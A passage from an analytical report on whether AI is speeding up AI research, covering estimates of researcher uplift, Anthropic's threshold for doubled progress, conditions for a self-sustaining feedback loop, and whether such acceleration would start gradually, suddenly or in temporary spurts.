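| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Greenblatt's rule requires 3.5 times the labour to double algorithmic progress and 5.3 times to double progress as a whole. Only the second number is comparable with Cotra's, and it lies within Cotra's range. The result depends most on the exponent. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give uplifts of 21 and 3.7 at a = 2.5. If algorithms supplied half of the growth, an exponent of 0.3 would produce the uplift of about 40 that Anthropic had implied and Greenblatt disputed.

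Greenblatt's rule has no equivalent of Cotra's last step, from 4–9 to about 10. The rule describes the pace at one moment and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose research labour has to double every year for progress to keep its old pace. After six months at twice that pace, researchers have used up a year's worth of ideas. To maintain that pace, they need twice the labour they started with, but hiring has supplied only 1.4 times as much. AI has to make up the difference, so its uplift must rise from 6.3 at the start to 8.8 after six months and 12.5 after a year. The required uplift therefore depends on how long the fast period has lasted, which METR's figures don't establish precisely.

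### Staff reports and what they imply

Cotra found it striking that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to indicate how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The polls' agreement with Cotra's estimate adds little, since plausible weights on labour would have allowed almost any estimate between 4 and 40.

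People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The same ratio would reduce an uplift of 12 to between 5.6 and 8, and METR had tentative reasons to think even the survey's figures were too high. The same month, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

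Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such claims by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If researchers were 7 times as fast, algorithmic progress would be 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. Losing 91% of experiment compute would cancel that gain, so Anthropic should prefer losing that much compute to losing its models. On Tadepalli's assumptions about staffing, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects few people at Anthropic would agree with either statement.

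OpenAI's November survey asked much the same question. The median answers were 40% of a team's headcount and 30% of its compute, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3. This is lower than the 1.7 calculated earlier because Tadepalli assumes that a team losing 40% of its people would lose less than 40% of its output. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 1.3 makes overall progress only about 10% faster.

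However, the researchers were comparing current AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. If that was 1.5, the total is about 2, which is still far below 12 and closer to the 2.8 that METR (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code output in the spring. Anthropic's models may help its researchers more than OpenAI's do, but a sixfold difference between two leading companies seems unlikely, so the polls at Anthropic are probably too high.

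### The part played by experiment compute

If uplift is lower than Cotra's estimate, something else must explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli suggests experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on its old trend. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if researchers gain nothing from AI. With that extra compute, doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of 3.0 instead of 5.3.

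Anthropic had a good reason to add experiment compute, because researchers who produce ideas faster can use more trials. Tadepalli calculates that if the company increased its research compute in proportion to the uplift, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. This is an inference from what a sensible company would do, not a measurement.

The share of the speedup attributed to AI also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the speedup from those chips too. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for judging whether acceleration can sustain itself, because a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the same gain.

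Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Its latest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although its reported level of research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI uplift now determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic may still have a large lead in unreleased models.

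### What an overall speedup can show about bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace of AI development without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will limit the speedup to several times today's pace.

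The constant-elasticity formula shows how wide the remaining range is. Suppose that labour and experiment compute start with equal weight, that experiment compute stays on trend, and that algorithms supplied two thirds of the old growth. Doubling overall progress then requires the following uplift:

| σ between labour and experiment compute | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Highest possible overall speedup |
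|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.89 | 7.0 | about 180 |
| 1 | 6.3 | no ceiling |

If the pace of progress has truly doubled, this model rules out σ = 0.5. It still allows σ = 0.7, at which progress would always stay below four times its old pace. An accurate measurement of uplift could distinguish between the last three rows, but current estimates range from 1.3 to 12. If the real speedup is 1.4, the figure for all developers, σ = 0.5 remains possible because it requires an uplift of only 4. It also remains possible if Anthropic doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, because an uplift of 3.3 is then enough.

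An overall speedup also can't show how close researchers are to a limit set by tasks that AI can't do. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 5.3 could mean that AI does 81% of the old work instantaneously, so that further gains in speed on that work would not raise the uplift. It could also mean that AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, which leaves room for the uplift to almost double, or 99% of it 5.5 times as fast, which leaves room for a further 19-fold gain. These cases look the same in the capability index until AI gets better at the tasks it already does. If progress then stopped speeding up, that would be much stronger evidence of a bottleneck than any single measurement.

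Davidson notes that if the acceleration didn't come from AI giving researchers more effective labour, then either hiring or experiment compute grew faster, or the same effort produced more progress than before. The last possibility would strengthen a different part of the feedback loop, the step from research effort to better models.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The forecast also concerns a company whose training compute is still growing. Davidson mentions that many of the best algorithms may emerge only at larger scales, as Gundlach's experiments suggested. If so, Anthropic's researchers may have doubled their pace partly because each generation of larger models gave them new algorithms to discover, and that source of progress would disappear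 if training runs stopped growing.

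## Capability milestones for the start of a feedback loop

Companies and forecasters have proposed several milestones for the start of a feedback loop. One is a doubling of the pace of progress. Others depend on which research tasks AI can do, or on whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips. A laboratory could reach these milestones years apart and in almost any order.

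### Milestones defined by tasks

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* track a series of increasingly capable systems. The group that wrote them revised the definitions in December 2025, when it published the AI Futures Model:

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, later called automated coder | Does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 30 copies for every human engineer running on 5% of the company's compute | Does all of an AI project's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
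| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Fully automates AI research, so that human researchers are no longer needed |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | Is ahead of the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one |

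The revised coding milestone is easier to reach because the AI only has to keep the project moving as fast as human coders could without AI. The previous version required the AI to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The AI's weakest skill determines when it reaches milestones like these. Suppose coding for AI research consists of 20 kinds of task, and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one by the end of 2028. If those chances were independent, AI would have only a 12% chance of being able to do all 20. The real chance would be higher, because a better model usually improves at many tasks together, but it can't exceed the chance for the hardest task.

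The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a poor marker for the start of acceleration. Researchers with 95% of their work automated could be up to 20 times as productive before their laboratory reaches that milestone.

An AI system can meet OpenAI's milestones while people still do the work it can't. OpenAI set the goal of building a "research intern" in autumn 2025 and, by its own measurements, reached it in September 2026. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, but the definition doesn't specify how often it has to succeed.

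OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This is a lower standard than the superhuman AI researcher, because people could still make some of the decisions. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a bolder forecast: a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

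### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in either of two ways. One is a task milestone, which requires models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

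- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI gave such help.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

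An extended period means at least three generations of models. Using the fastest such period as the baseline prevents the company from exaggerating its progress by choosing a slow one.

The policy illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with a company whose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold a year. At twice that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, as much as it previously grew in two. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold that year, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

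*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements through the filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. Three days later, METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, and Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

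A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's expected progress.

The threshold is hard to apply precisely. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the factor was 1.97. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any existing measure of progress, so nobody can tell from such figures when the threshold is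 crossed.

Counting expected progress makes sense for a safety rule, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic hasn't published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The requirement that AI cause a substantial part of the acceleration is also lenient. Tadepalli suspects that AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration, but even that could be enough to meet it.

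### When the loop sustains itself

People often call the feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. In a note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. The paper instead focuses on when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, which requires algorithmic efficiency to grow faster as its level rises, with outside inputs held fixed.

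Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three factors, here called r, u and c:

r × u × c > 1

The returns to research, r, are the percentage by which a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. In the growth equation that Whitfill and Wu used, r equals λ/(1−φ), so it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work (lower λ) or when ideas quickly get harder to find (lower φ). When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year before agents did much research, which makes r equal to 1.

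The factor u measures how capability raises research effort. It is the proportional increase in effort for each additional point on Epoch's capability index.

The last factor, c, measures how much efficiency raises capability. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, so c is 6.5. This scale fits the acceleration at Anthropic well. Effective compute growing 9-fold a year would add 14 points a year to the index, close to the old trend of about 15 on the company's own version of the index. Growth of 81-fold would add 29, close to the new trend of about 29.

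With r = 1 and c = 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

To see why 15% is the dividing line, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles, which adds 4.5 points to the index. If research effort grows 15.4% per point, compounded continuously, it doubles too. With r = 1, and if additional researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so twice the effort completes it in the same time as the last. At 9% per point, effort would grow only 1.5-fold, and the next doubling would take a third longer.

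Cunningham and colleagues estimate the recent value at 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported being about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4/16, or 9% per point. With that value, the product of the three factors is about 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

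That figure is probably too high as an average, because the staff reports are likely to be exaggerated and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, even a true fourfold uplift would mean less than 5% per point.

However, an average doesn't show whether the rate has risen recently. If the uplift had risen from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight, the rate would have risen from 5% to 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They call the calibration very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

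### Returns to research

The calibration depends heavily on r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, who consider the uncertainty substantial. A higher r lowers the increase in research effort that each index point has to bring:

| Assumption | r | Required increase per point |
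|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple every year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 13% |
| Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, effort triples every year | 1.7 | 9% |
| Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 1.9 | 8% |

At 9% per point, the loop would be borderline if r were 1.7 and self-sustaining if r were 1.9, so the finding that it is too weak is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. At 5% per point, the loop would be too weak in every row.

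The third row may overstate r because it combines a recent rate of efficiency growth with an older rate of effort growth. If agents have made total effort grow faster than threefold a year, r is lower. Leaving out an input can also overstate r. Suppose efficiency and total effort both triple in a year, but the number of researchers only doubles. Dividing by the growth in researchers alone would give an r of ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, when the true value is 1.

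Full automation simplifies the condition. If better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, u × c is at least 1, and the loop sustains itself whenever r is above 1. This is equivalent to the earlier condition φ + λ > 1. Diminishing returns gradually slow progress if r is below 1, and progress continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Within that range, the rise would take about 14 months at r = 1.9 but three years at r = 1.2, assuming that doubling initially takes 4.5 months and researchers don't duplicate work.

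### Passing one milestone and failing another

Anthropic may be in this position now. It considers its threshold for doubled progress met, based on the progress it expects, but its newest model isn't close to replacing its researchers. The rough calibration also suggests that its feedback loop isn't yet self-sustaining. In that case, progress would slow again if the company stopped hiring and adding compute, even though AI had helped double the pace.

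A different laboratory could replace its entire research staff and still not double its pace of research. If labour and experiment compute were strong complements, with σ = 0.5 and the other assumptions used earlier, unlimited labour would raise the overall speedup to only 1.7. An AI could also meet Anthropic's task milestone while costing up to five times as much as the people it could replace. A company with a system that expensive might keep its staff and see little change at first.

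A loop can become self-sustaining long before progress is fast, because the condition depends on how much each improvement adds, not on how much AI has added so far. Suppose each index point raises research effort by 16% and r is 1. The product is 1.04, which is above 1, so the loop sustains itself. But each doubling of efficiency would take 97% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the pace of progress would take about seven years to double. The company would hardly notice that the loop had become self-sustaining, and the acceleration could still end if the factors later fell.

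### What to measure

The most useful record for a task milestone is of the tasks that AI does worst, because the share of work that AI leads, which reached 26% at Anthropic in August, can keep rising while people still do a few tasks entirely themselves. Epoch's scale from 0 to 5 is better suited to tracking those tasks, provided that companies publish ratings for individual tasks. A stricter test would be to run whole research projects without people and record where the projects stop.

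Tracking the pace of progress requires capability scores for unreleased models as well as released ones. Outsiders would also need data on the growth in staff, training compute and experiment compute to work out how much of an acceleration comes from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how quickly efficiency improves and what fraction of research contributions AI produces.

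Researchers can't estimate the strength of the loop without data that companies mostly keep private. To estimate r, they need the growth of algorithmic efficiency and of each research input, with each input weighted by its share of spending. To estimate c, they need efficiency measured at several training sizes, because Gundlach's results suggest that better algorithms don't help equally at every size.

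The hardest factor to measure is u. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one point apart, nobody could reliably tell a 9% gain from a 15% gain. If they were eight points apart, the teams with the newer model would do about twice as much research in the first case and 3.4 times as much in the second. Researchers might refuse to use the older model, as some developers in METR's trial refused to work without AI.

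OpenAI's November survey was a simple version of this comparison, and it implied an uplift of 1.3x to 1.7x over GPT-5.2. If we assume for illustration that the newer models score 12 points higher than GPT-5.2, that uplift works out to 2–4% more output per researcher for each point. Even with an r of 1.9, the feedback loop would need about 8% per point.

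## Whether the acceleration would begin gradually or suddenly

The feedback loop could strengthen a little with each new model, or it could stay weak for years and then strengthen abruptly. Much depends on how AI takes over the last research tasks. Under Amdahl's law, if AI completes its tasks instantly, the researcher uplift is 1 divided by the share of the original work that people still do.

Suppose AI has already automated half of the work. It might take over another ten percentage points of the old work each year, or it might halve the share left to people each year:

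| Year | Left to people (ten points a year) | Uplift | Left to people (halving) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 3 | 20% | 5 | 6.3% | 16 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 5 | 0% | no ceiling | 1.6% | 64 |

If automation advances by ten percentage points a year, the uplift rises by 25% in the first year, doubles in the fourth, and has no upper limit in the fifth, even though AI itself doesn't change abruptly. If the unautomated share halves each year instead, the uplift doubles every year. This path is smoother and also faster until the fifth year, so the acceleration could begin gradually and still be fast.

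The jump in the fifth year is smaller if AI's speed is limited. The uplift goes from 9.2 to 100 in that year if AI does its tasks 100 times as fast as people, but only from 5.3 to 10 if AI is ten times as fast. A sudden start therefore requires AI that is already extremely fast at the tasks it has taken over.

Scarce experiment compute would also make the jump smaller. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the old growth, then under Greenblatt's rule, increasing uplift from 9.2 to 100 raises the overall speedup from 2.6 to 8.7. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the same increase raises the overall speedup only from 1.9 to 2.8. People outside the company might not notice that the last research task had been automated.

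### Reasons to expect a gradual start

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known argument for a gradual start in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. AI that can do nearly all of a laboratory's research should therefore exist before AI that can do all of it.

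Christiano forecast that output across the whole world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than normal economic growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Christiano's debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

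However, a slightly worse system can be much less useful if the work it can't do holds up everything else. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but has no major effect on output until it is close to transforming everything. This is the ten-points-a-year calculation applied to an economy instead of a laboratory. Christiano's argument is good evidence that AI's abilities will improve gradually, but weaker evidence that output will grow gradually.

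In Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, AI research accelerates continuously, but most of the acceleration comes near the end. AI automates tasks in order, starting with the easiest. As Scott Alexander summarises it in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, early coding assistants speed up research a little, and later systems close to human level do the vast majority of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than they would without AI, and the later stages take much less.

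The final acceleration is less abrupt if AI can help people with the last tasks before it can do them alone. Suppose people still do 10% of the old work, and AI lets them do it in half the time. The uplift then reaches 20x, instead of 10x, before AI automates the last task. OpenAI's agents went through a stage of partial ability on tasks of two to four hours, completing 23% of them without help in March 2026 and 46% in October.

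Adoption takes time too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that AI actually does, because regulation or slow adoption can leave a gap between the two. This gap probably matters less inside AI companies than elsewhere, since their staff often use new models before the public does. But the companies also depend on outside decisions about data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and slower growth in compute would make any acceleration more gradual.

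Automation in 2025 and 2026 looks gradual, although it was fast. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds, and that they can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, with people and AI sharing most of the rest. All of this evidence comes from tasks that were relatively easy for AI, so it is a weak guide to whether the hardest tasks will be automated in the same way.

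### How a sudden start could happen

One remaining task can keep large improvements in everything else from having much effect until AI can do that task too. Suppose AI has automated 90% of the old work, and its speed at that work rises from 10 times that of people to 1,000 times. The uplift rises only from 5.3 to 9.9, because people still take as long as before to do the other 10%. If AI then learns to do that 10% at the same speed, the uplift jumps to 1,000.

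A sudden acceleration requires the last task to stay almost entirely human until it is automated. A company with so much to gain would work hard to automate that task, and would probably get partial help from AI first. The effort might still fail for a long time if the task had no clear measure of success, as with choosing research directions.

AI might also become able to do several tasks at once because they depend on the same skill. Suppose people still do four tasks that each took 5% of the old working time. If AI takes them over one at a time, the uplift rises from 5 to 6.7, then 10, then 20 before AI takes over the last one. If one new ability is enough for all four, the uplift goes straight from 5 to the limit set by AI's speed.

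Learning on the job is a plausible candidate for such a shared skill. Toner and colleagues, reporting on the July 2025 workshop, noted that models couldn't build up skills over time as people do. An agent with that ability might get better at planning, debugging and judging results all at once. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a partial precedent, since it coincided with Epoch AI's index rising 90% faster. But people still had to do most of the research afterwards, so a broadly useful skill can bring a sudden improvement without enabling AI to do every research task.

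The final argument for a sudden start is that companies can copy AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that shortly after AI can do everything a remote research worker does, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. A small improvement in ability would be enough, if it took a model from slightly below the required level to slightly above it.

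The number of copies a company could run at first depends on their cost. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers assumes today's running costs. If the first system able to do the whole job needed 100 times as much compute, the range would be 20,000 to 2 million, which is still more than the thousands of people a frontier company employs. The number could then grow quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model of given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

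The copies would still have to share the company's experiment compute. They would also add little if people still had to do even one essential task, so this argument supports a sudden start to the acceleration only after full automation.

### Growth spurts

The acceleration could also begin and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". In their example, training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, so that

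1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall algorithmic efficiency, A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI helps to improve only A₂.

Suppose the first process accounts for 10% of the compute and the second for 90%. If A starts at 1, A₁ is 10 and A₂ is about 1.1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to 5.3, and another tenfold gain raises it to 9.2. A can't pass 10 until the first process improves. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time.

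In practice, people would keep improving the first process. Suppose both efficiencies used to double every year, and AI now makes the second double every three months while the first stays on its old trend. Overall progress then speeds up and slows down again:

| Years since AI began to help | Second process's share of compute | Pace of progress relative to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.7 |
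| 0.5 | 76% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 53% | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 28% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.1 |

A measurement after 18 months would give a factor of 1.9, the same as the acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, even though the spurt would be nearly over. A single measurement therefore can't distinguish a temporary spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration.

A spurt can end sooner if the process that AI improves is close to a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already run at 50% of maximum efficiency, and so can become at most twice as efficient. The earliest gains may come from work like kernel optimization, since its results are easy to check.

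But one spurt could produce the AI that starts the next. In the table, efficiency ends up ten times as high as on the old trend, which is equivalent to about 15 points on Epoch's index. That is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and AI took over most of Anthropic's coding between those two releases. Another gain of that size might be enough for AI to start improving the first process. Progress would then come in spurts, slowing whenever AI reached work it couldn't yet do.

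*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which divides how much a gain in capability helps later research by how much harder that research becomes. The self-improvement loop amplifies improvements while this ratio is above 1. In one version, capability x runs from 0 (today's level) to 1 (the limit of current methods), and the difficulty is 2/(1−x). If the help from AI stays at 5, the ratio starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at x = 0.6. Beyond that point, the loop weakens unless a new method moves the limit. The value of 5 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured where the limit lies.

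### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

A spurt lasts if AI takes over the next bottleneck before the current gains run out. Davidson studied this with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek in a 2026 paper on when automating AI research produces explosive growth. Chan and colleagues report its finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but they consider this only indirect evidence.

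The paper includes hardware because the software and hardware feedback loops can reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general condition for this. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software advances arrive 0.7% faster and hardware advances 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware advances arrive 0.7% faster and software advances 0.4% faster. Neither loop could accelerate growth alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both technologies improve by 1%, advances in each arrive 1.1% faster, so growth accelerates. New hardware takes years to design and build, so an acceleration that depended on it would probably start gradually.

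In the table of uplifts at the start of this section, AI takes over tasks on a fixed timetable of one step per year. Suppose instead that each step requires a fixed amount of AI progress, equal to a year's worth at the old pace, and that the pace rises in proportion to the uplift. If the share of work left to people falls by ten percentage points per step, the five steps take 6, 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2 months, so full automation arrives after 18 months instead of five years. If that share halves at each step, the steps take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Together they never take more than a year, so the uplift grows without limit within that year, even though people always have some work left.

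In practice, progress would respond less strongly than that. Under Greenblatt's rule with experiment compute fixed, each halving would take 68% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take about 26 months. If each halving needed more than 1.46 times as much research as the last, each would take longer than the one before. This kind of explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining work faster than new ideas become harder to find.

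It also needs the loop to run ever faster. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time" and shows that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. In the halving example with a proportional response, the tenth step would have to take less than nine hours. If training and testing a new model took at least a month, the steps would stop getting shorter after the fourth, though the uplift would still double every month.

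Ord also questions the equation behind many forecasts of sudden growth. Models often make the growth of capability proportional to capability raised to some power r. Any r above 1 then leads to infinite capability by a finite date, so acceleration always ends in an explosion. But if growth is proportional to A × log A, where A is capability, progress accelerates forever and capability never becomes infinite. Nobody knows which equation describes AI research, so a forecast of an explosion may depend as much on the choice of equation as on the data.

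Burtsev's model has a comparable limit. Even with more researchers or compute, each development cycle can multiply an improvement's effects by no more than the amplification ratio. With a ratio of 1.5, the effects grow by at most half per cycle, so a laboratory with a three-month cycle would need at least five months to double them. When the ratio first passes 1, the effects grow so slowly that the change looks like ordinary progress.

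### What each view predicts

Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Their report describes lasting bottlenecks, an "expanding pie" of new human work, and two scenarios in which AI automates an ever larger share of research. In the first of these two, AI's contribution grows from perhaps a 20% boost to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold as each bottleneck is removed. In the second, research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off.

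The same observation can support different forecasts. In 2025, someone who expected slow progress could point out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer, and predict that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, one observer may see a rising share of automated tasks as acceleration, while another may reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, so automating them only brings research closer to the next bottleneck.

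*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen. Tadepalli says the field has no agreed way to measure research automation and no clear idea of what data would measure the feedback loop behind such an explosion.

The different views still lead to different expectations:

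| View | Pace of progress | Research work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual start | Rises somewhat with each new model | AI gets steadily better at its worst tasks before it takes them over |
| Sudden start | Changes little while AI improves at tasks it already does, then jumps | A few tasks stay almost entirely human until one model takes over several |
| Growth spurt | Rises, then falls back towards the old trend | Gains come mostly from work that is easy to check, such as kernels |
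| Lasting bottlenecks | Levels off at a higher pace | People spend nearly all their time on the same few tasks |
| Expanding pie | May be fast | People keep moving to tasks that didn't exist before |

The next readings may not show which of these views is right. If the share of work that AI leads at Anthropic kept rising by 25 points every five months, it would reach 51% in January 2027. If the remaining share instead kept shrinking by about a quarter every five months, the figure would be 45%. An AI model assigns these ratings, and its errors could easily be as large as that six-point difference. By June 2027 the figures would be 76% and 59%, which should be easier to tell apart. Either pattern could also fail to continue, since both are based on only two readings.

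The most informative tasks may be the last to show any change. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy. They warn that AI may show little progress on the top rungs until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. Shorter intervals would support forecasts of rapid automation, but someone who expects a wall could still place it at the top rung. The forecast of a spurt is easier to test, because it implies that the pace will fall within a few years even as models keep improving at the work they already do.
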